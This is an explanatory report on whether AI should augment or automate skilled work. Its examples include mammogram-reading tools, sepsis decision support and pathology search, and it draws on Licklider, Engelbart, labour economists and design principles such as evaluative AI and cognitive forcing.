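# Augmentation or automation: how AI should support skilled workers

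## What augmentation and automation mean in skilled work

Augmentation and automation are two ways of using artificial intelligence (AI) in skilled work. In augmentation, the AI supports a person's thinking, but the person still produces the result. In automation, the AI produces the result, with or without a person checking it. A skilled worker, or expert, is someone with years of training or practice in the task, such as a radiologist or an airline pilot. The choice between augmentation and automation is older than current AI. In the early 1960s, the computer pioneers J. C. R. Licklider and Douglas Engelbart argued for machines that would strengthen human thinking, while other researchers were trying to build machines that could think on their own.

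### One scan, three designs

A radiologist reads mammograms, the breast X-rays that screening programmes use to find cancer early. Her hospital could give her software that marks places on the image worth a closer look or proposes a diagnosis, or it could let software report the scans without her.

Companies have sold marking tools since the early 2000s, as Constantin (2026) notes in *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI*. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, defined them in *Radiology Devices; Reclassification of Medical Image Analyzers* (2020) as software that directs a clinician's attention to parts of an image that may be abnormal. Under that definition, a marking tool neither replaces the radiologist's review nor recommends a diagnosis. Almost anyone would call this augmentation, because the tool circles a patch of tissue and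 the radiologist has to work out what it is.

Diagnosis tools go further. The US Code of Federal Regulations, under *Radiological computer-assisted diagnostic software for lesions suspicious of cancer*, covers software that characterises a patch of abnormal tissue as suspicious, and leaves the diagnosis and the care of the patient to the clinician. Some newer tools write prose as well. Aidoc's First Read drafts preliminary report text for chest X-rays, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026). (The designation speeds up the FDA's review. It does not clear the product for sale.)

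Software that reports mammograms without a radiologist is newer. In September 2026 the Berlin company Vara (2026) announced a European certification for what it calls autonomous triage, which it says is the first of its kind for breast AI. This is automation for the examinations the AI classifies as clearly normal, because it reports them and no radiologist reads them. Every other examination still goes to at least one radiologist.

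The diagnosis tool is harder to classify because it recommends a finished answer, which the radiologist can accept, change or reject. If she forms her own view of the scan before reading the recommendation, the AI helps her test her result, which is augmentation. If she reads the recommendation first, glances at the image and signs, the AI has produced the result and she has checked it, which is automation. *Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) counts both cases as augmentation, because the AI supplies information or a recommendation and the human remains responsible for the decision. The US rule doesn't distinguish between them either. Responsibility is the easier test to apply, but it is a weak one because a doctor can be responsible for a diagnosis she has barely thought about.

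A better test of whether AI augments or automates work is how much of their own procedure workers keep. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) compared the steps people took on the same tasks with and without AI. Workers without AI matched one another's steps 84.0% of the time. Workers who used AI for augmentation matched those without AI 76.8% of the time, so they were still doing recognisably the same job. When workers used AI for automation, the match fell to 40.3%, and much of their work became communicating with the AI and reviewing and debugging its output.

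Whether software augments or automates depends on how it is used. Vara also sells decision support and independent second reading, and the same monitoring system can run behind all of its products, but the radiologist's role differs in each. This difference matters for evidence too. Constantin points out that Vara's headline study, of 461,818 women, tested a different mode from the one that received the certificate.

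### Three senses of "augmentation"

Writers use "augmentation" in at least three senses, often without noticing when they switch between them. So far, this report has used it to mean a kind of design in which the AI supports the person's thinking.

In the second sense, augmentation means a measured gain in performance. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), use "human augmentation" to mean that a person with AI performs better than a person alone. This definition applies regardless of who does the thinking, so a radiologist who copied every answer from an AI that outperformed her would count as augmented.

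The third sense comes from labour economics, where a technology augments workers if it raises demand for their labour and displaces them if it lowers that demand. Irons and colleagues cite an influential 2003 version by the economists Autor, Levy and Murnane, in which machines can substitute for people in routine tasks and should complement them in the rest. An experiment on people at a screen cannot measure demand for labour, which depends on how many scans patients need and how many radiologists a hospital decides it can do without.

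The marking tool is augmentation by design, but whether it is a gain depends on what one measures. The FDA will not clear such a tool without test results showing that it improves readers' diagnostic accuracy, so a cleared tool should be a gain in accuracy. It may not save time, however. Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's centre for AI in medicine and imaging, says in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that detection tools can in some ways slow radiology down, because radiologists have to track down every detection and sort the true ones from the false. Better accuracy could also reduce demand for radiologists. If the marks made one reader as accurate as two, a screening programme that now pays for two readings of each mammogram might pay for only one. Some radiologists would then lose work, even though the tool had supported their thinking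 and improved their accuracy.

Autonomous triage is designed to automate, but it may not reduce demand for radiologists. Constantin describes a shrinking radiologist workforce and screening programmes that keep widening the ages they cover. Under those conditions, the AI may take over readings that no radiologist was free to do. This is a guess about staffing, and no trial of the software's accuracy would settle it.

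*The AI Skills Shift*, a 2026 paper, slips from one sense to another. It sorts 3,364 patterns of interaction from the Anthropic Economic Index, a data set on how people use the AI model Claude, and finds 78.7% augmentation and 21.3% automation. It then treats the split as a challenge to the idea of AI as a "job killer". But the fact that someone works closely with an AI in a conversation doesn't show whether their employer will need them next year. The figure is doubtful even as a description of design, because the largest group counted as augmentation is feedback loops, in which people repeatedly refine what the AI has produced. Much of that could equally be called automation with a person correcting it.

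The balance between automation and augmentation also varies with how people access the AI. Anthropic (2025) found a nearly even split among conversations on its chat site. Among requests through its programming interface, which businesses use to build Claude into their own software, 77% showed automation and 12% augmentation. Most of the automation was delegation, or handing over a whole task and receiving the result.

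*When Does AI Augment Work?* (2026), a white paper from a research workshop, reserves "genuine" augmentation for a redesigned workflow that creates lasting net value, keeps meaningful human control, has clear procedures for accountability and recovery, and leaves people ways to learn and progress. These are sensible goals, but building them into the definition gets in the way of research. A design that supported people's thinking but eroded their skills would not count as augmentation, so nobody could ask whether augmentation erodes skills. Defining augmentation by its design alone leaves that question open to evidence, along with whether augmentation produces a gain and how it affects jobs.

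### Stages and levels

The labels "augmentation" and "automation" are too coarse for most real systems. The standard finer scheme comes from research on how people operate complex machines. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding on an action, and carrying it out. A designer can automate each stage to a different level, from fully manual to fully automatic.

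Irons and colleagues trace a ten-step scale of automation back to Sheridan and Verplank in 1978. At the lowest level, the person does everything. At successively higher levels, the machine suggests options, recommends one, or acts unless the person vetoes it. At the highest level, it acts without human intervention.

Under this scheme, the marking tool automates part of the first stage, because it steers where the radiologist looks, and a little of the second, because the software has to analyse the image to know what to mark. It leaves the decision and the report entirely to her. The diagnosis tool automates the analysis to a high level and the decision to a moderate level, since it makes a recommendation but the radiologist decides. If it also drafts the report, it automates part of the fourth stage. Vara's triage fully or almost fully automates all four stages for the scans it closes,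 but at least one radiologist still reads and decides on the scans it passes on.

The scheme helps identify what people disagree about. Hardly anyone objects to software that fetches last year's scan. People disagree mostly about the third stage, making decisions. Irons and colleagues conclude from earlier research that automating this stage brings fewer benefits and more problems than automating the other three. Parasuraman and colleagues wanted designers to judge each combination of stage and level first by its effects on human performance, then by the automation's reliability and the consequences of a wrong decision, because automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". Critics complain that a scale of levels leaves out the back-and-forth between person and machine. This is a fair point about chat-based AI, where one conversation can move through all four stages in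 a few minutes.

### How experts decide

The decision stage is special partly because of how experts decide without a machine. The psychologist Gary Klein, who studied fire commanders, found that they seldom compared several options. They recognised a fire as a familiar kind, which brought to mind a workable course of action and a sense of what ought to happen next. They then imagined carrying out the action, and if they foresaw a problem, they altered it or moved on to another. Much of the knowledge behind such recognition is tacit, meaning that experts have it from experience and cannot easily write it down as rules.

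Recognition depends on what is usually called situation awareness. Irons and colleagues use the psychologist Mica Endsley's definition, in which a person perceives the elements of the environment, understands what they mean and predicts how they will change. For example, a pilot sees the airspeed dropping, understands that ice is building up on the wings and foresees a stall. People have to keep this awareness current because their mental checks depend on it.

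When software gives the radiologist a finished answer, such as "suspicious", it has already done the noticing and recognising. She only has to check an answer she did not come up with, perhaps with a less complete understanding of the scan than she would have built herself. She also reasons backward, from a proposed answer to grounds for accepting or rejecting it, instead of forward, from the facts of the case to a decision. A tool that circles part of the scan interferes less, because she still has to recognise what is inside the circle, although it might lead her to hurry over the rest of the image. Process support helps with gathering and comparing information without offering an answer, and is meant to leave the whole sequence, from noticing to checking, to the expert.

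If the AI recognises tumours better than she does, it may be better for her to skip that step. But skipping steps becomes a worry when the AI fails. Irons and colleagues describe the "out-of-the-loop error", in which a person whom the system has excluded from the work has to step in and correct it but lacks the awareness to do so. They report that automating information gathering can improve situation awareness, while automating the decision reduces it.

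The evidence on that last claim is mixed. In an experiment with a dynamic control task, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* found lower workload, higher situation awareness and only slightly better performance when the machine selected among the options. Perhaps people who do not have to choose have more attention left for watching. But performance in the same experiment was significantly worse when human and machine generated the options together than when either did it alone.

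### Reliance and the two yardsticks

Overreliance means following an AI's advice when it is wrong, and underreliance means ignoring it when it is right. Correcting one can easily worsen the other, since a doctor who learns to distrust all of the AI's advice will reject the good along with the bad.

Some invented numbers show how the two combine. Suppose a radiologist judges 100 scans as cancer or no cancer and gets 80 right, while the AI gets 90 right, and both are wrong on 4. They disagree on 22 scans, and the AI is right on 16 of those and she is right on 6. When she reads the scans with the AI's answers in front of her, she sticks to her own wrong answer on 10 of the 16 (underreliance) and gives up her own right answer on 2 of the 6 (overreliance). Together they get 84 right.

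The pair's score of 84 is a success compared with the 80 she would have got alone, but it is 6 below the 90 that the AI, the better of the two, would have got alone. Combining them could have helped, because the pair would have reached 96 if she had called every disagreement correctly. But to beat the AI, she can make at most 5 wrong calls in 22 disagreements, and accepting all its answers would only match its score.

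The right comparison depends on the decision being made. A hospital that will keep its radiologists anyway, and is deciding whether to buy them software, needs to know how much better they perform with it than without it. A hospital deciding whether a radiologist should read the scan at all needs to know whether radiologist and software together perform better than the software alone. Under US device rules, a tool must pass only the first comparison. Makers of diagnostic tools must also report how the software performs by itself, but the Code of Federal Regulations entry does not require doctor and software together to do better than that.

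The latest pooled figures come from Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), who in *AutoAnalysis* combined experiments on generative AI and expressed each result as a difference between average scores, divided by the spread of the scores. People with AI scored 0.53 higher on this scale than people alone, across 1,955 results from 420 papers. But they scored 0.35 lower than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. This second figure is based on only 171 results because most of the experiments didn't measure the AI alone.

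## The case for supporting the worker's own thinking

Those averages come from tasks that end in an answer someone can score. Experts spend much of their day on the work that comes before an answer, such as finding the right figures and getting them into a usable form, and the oldest argument for augmentation starts with that work. Later writers argued that good tools change how people think, and economists added that workers have little bargaining power if a machine can imitate them.

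### Licklider's working hours

Licklider could find no time-and-motion study of scientific thinking, so in the spring and summer of 1957 he tried to record what he did during the hours he counted as work. He reported in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960) that he spent about 85% of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think. At one point he had to compare six experiments on how well people understand speech against background noise. No two experimenters had measured the ratio of speech to noise in the same way, so he spent several hours converting their figures. Once the figures were comparable, he saw what he needed in a few seconds.

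If a machine had done all of that preparation and taken none of his time, he could have done nearly seven times as much thinking in the same hours. That is an upper limit, since someone has to tell the machine what to prepare. He also noticed that he had been choosing problems largely by whether the clerical work was feasible. With a machine to do that work, he might have attempted different problems, which may matter more than the time saved.

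Licklider's evidence is weak. He was his only subject, he acknowledged that the sample was inadequate, and he gave up on the detailed log he had planned because keeping records was becoming his main activity.

Licklider divided the work between people and computers based on this record and on what computers of the time did well. People would set the goals, form hypotheses, choose the criteria and judge the results. They would also handle rare situations for which the computer had no routine. The computer would turn hypotheses into models, test them against data, run simulations and plot graphs. Most of these computer tasks are process support. Licklider also gave the computer some diagnosis and pattern-matching, and simple evaluations of possible actions, but he expected it to be clearly secondary to people in diagnosis.

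He contrasted this partnership with systems that engineers had tried and failed to automate fully. The operators of those systems did whatever had proved too hard to automate, and were there "more to help than to be helped". A radiologist whose only job was to sign the software's reports would be in much the same position.

Current AI can match patterns and propose hypotheses, so Licklider's list no longer separates what people do well from what machines do well. He half expected this, because he thought machines might in time outdo the human brain at most kinds of thinking, and he made his case for the period before that happened. An Air Force study group had guessed that machines alone would not do much thinking of military importance until 1980. He reckoned this left about five years to build the partnership and 15 to use it, though he added that the 15 might be 10 or 500.

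### Engelbart's whole system

Licklider wanted to take chores away from the thinker. Engelbart wanted to know what else would change once they were gone. Engelbart (1962), in *Augmenting Human Intellect*, defined augmentation as increasing a person's capability to approach a complex problem, understand it and solve it, including problems that had seemed insoluble. What he proposed to improve was a trained person together with everything that person thinks with:

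- artefacts, meaning physical tools, including computers
- language, meaning the concepts a person divides the world into and the symbols for them
- methodology, meaning procedures and strategies for solving problems
- training in the use of all of these

One of Engelbart's examples is an imaginary typewriter with a pen-like reader. The writer runs the reader over a passage in an old draft, and the machine types it into the new one. This saves retyping, but Engelbart expected wider effects. If redrafting takes almost no effort, a writer can put down thoughts in any order and sort them out later, as people now do with word processors. It also becomes practical to keep more elaborate notes and to adopt working methods that would once have taken too long.

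He also imagined an architect designing a house on a steep hillside at a computer screen. The architect enters the floor slab and the walls and looks at the building from the road. The computer calculates that one window will throw glare onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. It shows the architect the consequences of each choice without proposing a house itself, and he continues reasoning from those consequences.

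Engelbart doubted that a lack of intelligence was what limited most people's effectiveness. If he was right, better tools and methods could achieve a great deal without anyone becoming cleverer. On this view, a study that gives doctors an unfamiliar AI tool for an afternoon may understate what the tool could do, because it doesn't change their methods or training. That is a reasonable point, but it can become an excuse, because people can always blame a disappointing result on too little training. Engelbart (1963) didn't use it as one. In *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect*, he called his framework tentative and wrote that improving the system would take experiments, since no existing theory could evaluate it. He wanted to begin with computer programmers and use each gain in effectiveness to help reach the next.

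### Handing over a problem or gaining a way to think

Carter and Nielsen (2017), in *Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Human Intelligence*, asked what machine learning, which was in its early days when Engelbart wrote, could add to his programme. They distinguished "cognitive outsourcing", in which a person gives the machine a problem and gets back an answer, from "cognitive transformation", in which a person gains new operations and representations to think with. Algebra is an old example of cognitive transformation. After Descartes showed in 1637 how to express geometry in algebra, people could think about curves in ways they could not before.

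Their main example is a tool for designing fonts. Suppose a designer has drawn a letter "A" and wants a bold version. Thickening every edge would begin to fill in the enclosed space at the top, and the letter would be harder to read. Experts know better, but their rules of thumb would be laborious to program. Carter and Nielsen instead used a neural network trained on more than 50,000 fonts, which can draw a letter of 4,096 pixels from only 40 numbers. Each font then has its own set of 40 numbers, and arithmetic on those numbers changes the design:

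bolder font = original font + *a* × (average of some bold fonts − average of some non-bold fonts)

A larger *a* makes the letter heavier. As the "A" gets bolder, its crossbar moves down and the enclosed space stays open, although nobody programmed that rule. Users can also make their own controls. For example, someone who picks five to ten fonts with serifs (the small strokes at the ends of letters) and five to ten without gets a control for serifs.

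The results were crude. Serifs started to vanish at heavy weights, and many of the capital Qs had no tail. A more serious difficulty is that a designer who moves the control and accepts the new "A" seems to have outsourced the bolding. She needn't learn why the crossbar moved. Carter and Nielsen conceded that the principle stayed hidden inside the model and that a better tool would bring it into view. They also offered no experiment to show that designers who used the tool came to think differently. Their distinction is a good one, but a tool falls on one side or the other according to what its user takes away from it, and that is hard to measure. (Principles for building such interfaces are a subject of their own.)

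They added that new ways of thinking would be worth having even if machines surpassed people at most cognitive tasks, just as learning to play chess well is worthwhile even though computers play it better. That may be a good reason for a designer to want the tool, but it gives her employer little reason to pay for it.

### Why imitation weakens workers

The economic argument is about what happens to people when employers have no reason to pay for their thinking. In *The Turing Trap* (2022), the Stanford economist Brynjolfsson argued that making machines more like people is a risky goal. The title refers to Alan Turing's 1950 test, which a machine passes if its answers are indistinguishable from a person's.

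His argument begins with the distinction between substitutes and complements. A machine that does what a worker already does is a substitute, and the employer can choose the cheaper of the two. If the machine instead lets the worker do something new, it is a complement, and the employer still needs the worker. Workers whom employers need can demand a share of what they produce, while those who are easy to replace lose that bargaining power, and with it some of their political influence.

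A government could in principle tax the owners of the machines and share out the proceeds. But the recipients would depend on whoever controlled the technology, and would have little to bargain with if the payments stopped. The trap is that people without power have no means of improving their position. Brynjolfsson compared it with free trade, where economists had proposed that the winners compensate the losers, but the winners went back on the deal once they had gained power.

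Skilled workers have bargaining power when the knowledge their employer needs is in their heads. A surgeon's employer cannot extract her knowledge and sell it, so it has to negotiate with her. If the same knowledge is in software, a company can own and copy it, and a few people can end up controlling it.

Brynjolfsson also argued that augmentation creates more wealth in the long run. If the mythical inventor Daedalus had automated all the work of ancient Greece, from herding sheep to bleeding the sick, the Greeks would have had plenty of leisure. But they would still have fallen far short of modern health and living standards, because most of the value created since then has come from goods and services they didn't have.

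Brynjolfsson gave several reasons why companies often don't choose augmentation, even if it is worth more. Researchers like to copy a human ability because they know it is possible. Managers see labour as their largest cost, and they can easily test a machine that takes over one existing task. Taxes also favour automation. If two companies each make a billion dollars in profit, but one employs a thousand people and the other employs nobody, the government collects much more from the first through payroll taxes and its workers' income tax. In 2021 the top US federal rate was 37% on income from work and 20% on long-term capital gains.

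Brynjolfsson's view has some historical support. Jet engines greatly increased the passenger-miles a pilot could fly in an hour, yet the number of pilots grew because so many more people flew. But he warned that the past doesn't guarantee the future. In 2018 he and two colleagues found no occupation, out of 950, in which machine learning could do every task, but that finding is now dated because it came before AI could write software or draft a report.

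The argument about knowledge also has a gap. An AI that supports experts often learns from their past cases, so augmentation, like automation, can move knowledge from people into the system.

### AI that makes expertise more valuable

In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) call a technology pro-worker if it makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. Expertise earns a good wage only if valuable work requires it and few people have it. School crossing guards and air traffic controllers both prevent collisions, but in the United States guards earn around $40,000 a year and controllers about $145,000. The difference arises because guards can learn the job in days, while controllers need years.

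They then sort technologies by their effect on that value.

| Type of technology | Example | Value of expertise | Pro-worker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour-augmenting | Electric cable stripper replaces a hand tool | May rise or fall | Ambiguous |
| Capital-augmenting | Lighter, faster cable stripper | May rise or fall | Ambiguous |
| Automating | Robot that installs cable | Falls | No |
| Creating new tasks | Fibre-optic networks that need skilled installers | Rises | Yes |
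| Levelling expertise | Fingertip sensor that replaces a laboratory blood-oxygen test | Rises for newcomers, may fall for incumbents | Ambiguous |

A cable stripper makes electricians faster, but they earn less if the price of installing cable falls by more than the amount of work grows. Like the marking tool for mammograms, it can help workers without protecting their jobs or pay. The economic case is therefore strongest for tools that let experts do something new.

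Acemoglu and colleagues illustrate this with three imaginary tools for aircraft mechanics. The first tells untrained people what to do, which destroys the value of a mechanic's training. The second, AMT Assistant, analyzes photographs and diagnostic data, suggests tests and repairs, and sets practice cases. It extends what trained mechanics can do, but also lets novices compete with experienced colleagues. The third, AMT Liftoff, trains aircraft mechanics to work on spacecraft. Only Liftoff counts as unequivocally pro-worker, because almost nobody does that job yet, so the added competition harms no one.

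A search system at the US patent office is the closest real tool to Licklider's idea. Examiners could spend a whole day sifting through thousands of documents for earlier inventions. With the new system, they mark a relevant document and get similar ones in seconds. By June 2024, almost 80% of examiners had used at least one of the office's AI search features. Acemoglu and colleagues tentatively call the system pro-worker, provided that examiners use the time to make deeper comparisons. If they only do the old work faster, the tool may simply save labour.

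The economists also discuss an assistant from Schneider Electric that drafts maintenance recommendations for engineers to correct. It reportedly halved the average time engineers took to complete a report, but there are no data on wages. The assistant learned from reports that engineers had written, which is how workers' expertise is transferred to software. One of the nine policies the economists propose is to discourage "expertise theft". The others include changing the tax code, giving workers more say, and investing in AI for health care and education.

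They also make the practical argument that an automated system must be nearly flawless, whereas a tool for an expert, such as a stethoscope, can be useful even if it is far from infallible. This argument works better for process support than for recommendations, because a stethoscope doesn't recommend a diagnosis, and an AI that does can lead a doctor to abandon a correct one. Automation also doesn't have to be flawless to be worth using if the people it replaces make more mistakes.

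Acemoglu and colleagues believe that companies underinvest in pro-worker AI, partly because managers may prefer tools that make well-paid workers easier to replace, even if those tools somewhat reduce productivity. They admit that no authoritative estimates exist and that they rely on anecdotes. Other economists question the whole category, including Gans, who doubts in *wtf is pro worker ai* that anyone knows what the term means.

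### What workers say they want

In a 2024 US survey by Lin and Parker, which Acemoglu and colleagues cite, 52% of workers were worried about AI's effect on their jobs. Those who used AI at work were more pessimistic, with 42% expecting it to reduce their opportunities, compared with 30% of those who didn't use it.

However, workers do not want to keep every task. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025) drew on responses from 1,500 US workers in 104 occupations about 844 tasks. For 46.1% of the tasks, workers were positive about automation by an AI agent, even after considering job losses and how much they enjoyed the work. These were mostly repetitive, low-value tasks, much like those that filled Licklider's day.

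AI may be aimed at the wrong tasks. In *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026) surveyed 202 US workers and 197 developers about 171 tasks. The tasks most exposed to AI, according to an index based on patents, tended to be ones that workers associated with creativity, happiness and freedom. A task counts as exposed if AI could plausibly do it or speed it up a lot, so the index covers augmentation as well as automation. The sample was also small, with as few as three workers judging each task. The team extended the ratings to 10,131 tasks by having language models imitate the respondents, but this added no data from real workers.

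The same survey found that developers aimed for AI systems that were polite, strict and imaginative, while workers preferred straightforward, tolerant and practical ones. Workers often described the developers' choices as friction.

The main objection to building what workers ask for is that these surveys recorded preferences, and people can prefer a way of working that produces more mistakes. A doctor may enjoy making diagnoses that software would make more accurately, but her patient has reason to care more about accuracy than about her enjoyment. Workers may even misjudge their own interests. Acemoglu and colleagues accept that some will resist pro-worker tools because they would have to learn new skills.

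Defenders of augmentation can reply that workers know things about their jobs that designers don't, including which tasks are drudgery and which need judgement. The mismatch Ranjit and colleagues found suggests that developers are poor at guessing. Workers are also fairly discriminating about technology. Hollywood screenwriters welcomed word processors, which saved them time, and went on strike in 2023 partly over AI that threatened to devalue their expertise. The meaning people find in a task also counts for something, even when a machine does it equally well. When the machine does it better, someone has to weigh that meaning against the extra errors a person would make, and a patient may weigh them differently from a doctor.

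## Design principles for augmentation

A developer who knows which tasks doctors want to keep still has to decide what to put on the screen and when. Researchers have proposed six main principles for making these decisions while leaving the thinking to the expert. The principles differ in what the system shows, what the expert then has to do, and which mistake the designer is trying to prevent.

An invented patient makes several of these principles easier to compare. A woman of 72 arrives in an emergency department with a fever, a fast pulse and low blood pressure. She is confused, and her daughter says she has been vomiting for two days. The doctor suspects sepsis, in which the body's reaction to an infection damages its own organs and can kill within hours. But dehydration could explain much of this, and no blood results are back yet. A conventional AI tool would calculate a risk score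 and send an alert if the score passed a threshold.

### Helping with the hardest step

Designers of process support first study experts to find out which step of their existing work gives them the most trouble. They then build AI for that step and leave the conclusion to the expert, so that the expert doesn't reason backward from the machine's answer. *Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger et al., 2024) describes this approach as helping people solve a task instead of trying to solve it for them. The hardest step varies from job to job. Pathologists struggle to find tiny tumours in huge images, while airline pilots who have to divert a flight struggle to collect scattered information about nearby airports.

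Choosing tests turned out to be the hard step for sepsis. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making*, interviewed five doctors and a nurse whose hospital had adopted a sepsis alert from Epic, a medical-records company, and all six ignored the alert. One emergency doctor said that anyone who followed it strictly would usually run three to four hours behind, because the model needs data that nobody has entered when a patient first arrives. The system also raised many false alarms, and staff had to respond to alerts even when they had already begun treatment.

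A better model might fix those faults, but it would not address the complaint that a risk score doesn't tell a doctor what to do next. "We want to be better at knowing what to order and when," one doctor said.

The team's prototype, SepsisLab, still predicts the patient's risk, both now and over the next four hours, but it also ranks the tests that nobody has run yet. For the woman in the emergency department, it would draw plausible values for the missing blood results at random, many times over, and predict her risk from each draw. If the predictions spread widely, the missing results matter. The software then estimates how much each test would narrow the spread:

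value of test *i* = *U* − *U*ᵢ

Here *U* is the current spread of the predictions, and *U*ᵢ is the average spread that would remain once the result of test *i* was known. The software estimates *U*ᵢ by trying 500 possible results, then lists the five most valuable tests. Before anyone draws blood, the doctor might click on lactate, which builds up in the blood when tissues are short of oxygen, and see how far that result would narrow the forecast.

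The ranking works well for the model. Without laboratory results, the model scored 0.79 at telling sepsis patients from others in stored hospital records, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.89 with only the 9.6% of results that the algorithm selected, and 0.90 with all of them.

The ranking may not work as well for doctors, because it measures the model's uncertainty and not theirs. A urine test might show the doctor where the infection is while hardly changing the risk score. The score also stays on the screen, so she can still start her reasoning from it. The same six clinicians tried SepsisLab on stored cases and liked it, although one warned against showing too much at once. The team recorded their opinions but did not measure their accuracy or speed.

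The pathology tool in *Rapid Assisted Visual Search* (Lindvall and Lundström, 2021) shows less of its model's output. It helps pathologists assess tissue for cancer, including lymph nodes from patients who have had colon cancer removed. Tumour cells in these nodes can mean that the cancer has spread. Pathologists had described checking them as relatively easy but tedious (Linköping University, 2022). The tool shows an overview of the tissue and then leads the pathologist to the areas most likely to contain a tumour. It doesn't show whether the model classed an area as cancer, or how confidently, so she has to judge each one herself. If she finds no tumour in any of them, she treats the sample as clear.

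That last step is safe only if the software misses very few tumours. The designers therefore set the threshold for sensitivity, the share of real tumours that the software marks, and accepted more false marks in return. Setting it for the highest accuracy would have counted a false mark as heavily as a missed tumour, even though a pathologist can dismiss a false mark at a glance and a missed tumour could leave the patient untreated.

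Even so, the search itself now depends on the machine. Lindvall warns that such models can go wrong when a laboratory changes its supplier of dye or dust settles on the scanner's glass, and a threshold that was sensitive enough in testing may not be sensitive enough then. As a safeguard, the pathologist can abandon the suggestions at any point and examine all the tissue as usual. Most users begin by doing so and rely on the AI more as they gain confidence, which means that they use the safeguard less as time goes on. (Six pathologists evaluated the tool, and they worked faster without a loss of quality.)

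### Evidence for and against

Evaluative AI is meant to prevent fixation, which is looking only for evidence that supports one idea. A doctor who has already made up her mind, for example, gains little from even a well-chosen test. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, introduces the principle with two imaginary friends. Bluster always gives you an answer and then defends it, while Prudence asks what you have in mind and gives you the evidence for and against it. Miller argues that most decision-support software is like Bluster, even when it explains itself, because the explanations only justify its own answer.

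With evaluative AI, the doctor chooses which hypotheses to examine, and the system lists the evidence for and against each without giving a verdict. If she selects sepsis, it lists the fever, fast pulse and low blood pressure as evidence for it. If she selects dehydration, it lists the vomiting, pulse and blood pressure as evidence for it and the fever as evidence against. She can see that the pulse and blood pressure do little to distinguish the two conditions, and that dehydration doesn't explain the fever.

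One way to calculate such lists is the weight of evidence, which Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, used to build and test a version of evaluative AI. In its standard form, the weight of a finding is

log (probability of the finding if the hypothesis is true ÷ probability of the finding if it is false)

Suppose that 80% of patients like this one have a fever if they have sepsis, and 20% have one if they don't. The ratio is 4 and the weight is its natural logarithm, about 1.4, so fever counts in favour of sepsis. A finding that is equally common with and without sepsis has a ratio of 1 and a weight of zero. A finding that is rarer with sepsis has a negative weight, and the system lists it as evidence against sepsis.

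Miller illustrates the idea with a sketch of a tool for diagnosing skin cancer. It highlights the three most likely of seven possible diagnoses and lets the doctor explore each. For basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, the evidence in favour includes the lesion's colour and occasional bleeding, and the evidence against includes its asymmetric shape and itchiness. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) turned the idea into working software that finds evidence for and against a diagnosis in images of skin lesions.

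A doctor can form an early judgement and still use evaluative AI. Miller cites a 2003 study by Rudolph of trainee anaesthetists. Those who fixated on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind did not do much better. The trainees who made the best decisions jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. Klein's fire commanders worked similarly. This suggests that a tool should test an expert's hunch rather than try to suppress it.

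Even software designed not to recommend an answer can steer people toward one. If it highlights three diagnoses and the right one is a fourth, the doctor may never consider it. If the screen shows six findings for sepsis and one against, most people will read that as a diagnosis of sepsis. The principle also demands effort from users, and *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) notes that they may prefer the ease of a simple recommendation. Miller recommends evaluative AI only for medium- and high-stakes decisions that people make fairly rarely and have time to explore. The stakes are high enough in the case of the woman in the emergency department, but her doctor may not have much time.

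### Answering before the machine does

Cognitive forcing keeps the recommendation but changes when the person sees it. In one version, the doctor has to record her own diagnosis before the software shows its risk score. In another, the score appears only after a delay, and in a third, she has to wait before moving on to the next case. All three are meant to stop her from accepting an answer without thinking about the patient.

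Airline crews already have a human version of this rule. One pilot told Zhang, Feger and colleagues that a captain should not begin by naming the airport he prefers, because the first officer will simply agree. If the first officer speaks first, the crew has two opinions to compare.

The rule requires the doctor to think first but doesn't help her do it. She gets nothing until she has committed herself, and then gets the same risk score as before. Miller calls this Bluster with a pause. Some versions show explanatory information while withholding the answer, but it concerns only that answer. Timing is also a problem. Zhang and Reicherts (2025), in *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI*, point out that people who have settled on a plan find it hard to take in advice that doesn't fit it. A rule meant to reduce overreliance could therefore increase underreliance. In the experiments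 Miller reviews, cognitive forcing reduced overreliance slightly, but participants liked it less than the alternatives.

### Questions about goals and plans

A doctor can reason carefully and still be working on the wrong question. A metacognitive scaffold prompts her to set a goal, split up the task and check her own thinking. For the woman with the fever, it might prompt the doctor to consider what she has to decide in the next hour, what can wait, and which result would change her mind. She may realise that she has to decide whether to start antibiotics before the results arrive, but that choosing between sepsis and dehydration can wait. The system can provide these prompts without estimating the patient's risk.

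Reicherts and two colleagues built a chatbot along these lines for experienced stock investors, who find it hard to stick to a strategy when the market moves. Its questions about an intended investment got investors to consider points they had neglected. But the questions followed fixed rules and sometimes had little to do with what the investor was thinking. Zhang and Reicherts expect language models to do better, because the models can respond to reasoning that people write in their own words. In a later tool, ExtendAI, the user writes an investment plan and the reasons for it, and the model inserts comments on what the plan overlooks. This combines a scaffold with a form of cognitive forcing, since the user must commit to a plan before getting any advice.

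*Understanding, Protecting, and Augmenting Human Cognition with Generative AI* (Tankelevitch, Kittur and colleagues, 2025) describes similar systems for designers, in which AI agents ask reflective questions and help plan and divide up the work. Another prototype helps people discover which criteria they care about in a decision by showing them concrete options and varying these systematically.

Scaffolds matter more with generative AI because it will answer a vague request with confident, finished prose. A person who has never worked out what she wants may not notice that the prose answers a different question. But if a scaffold always divides up the task for her, she may stop doing that herself. It may also be unnecessary for an experienced emergency doctor who already has a plan before the first question appears.

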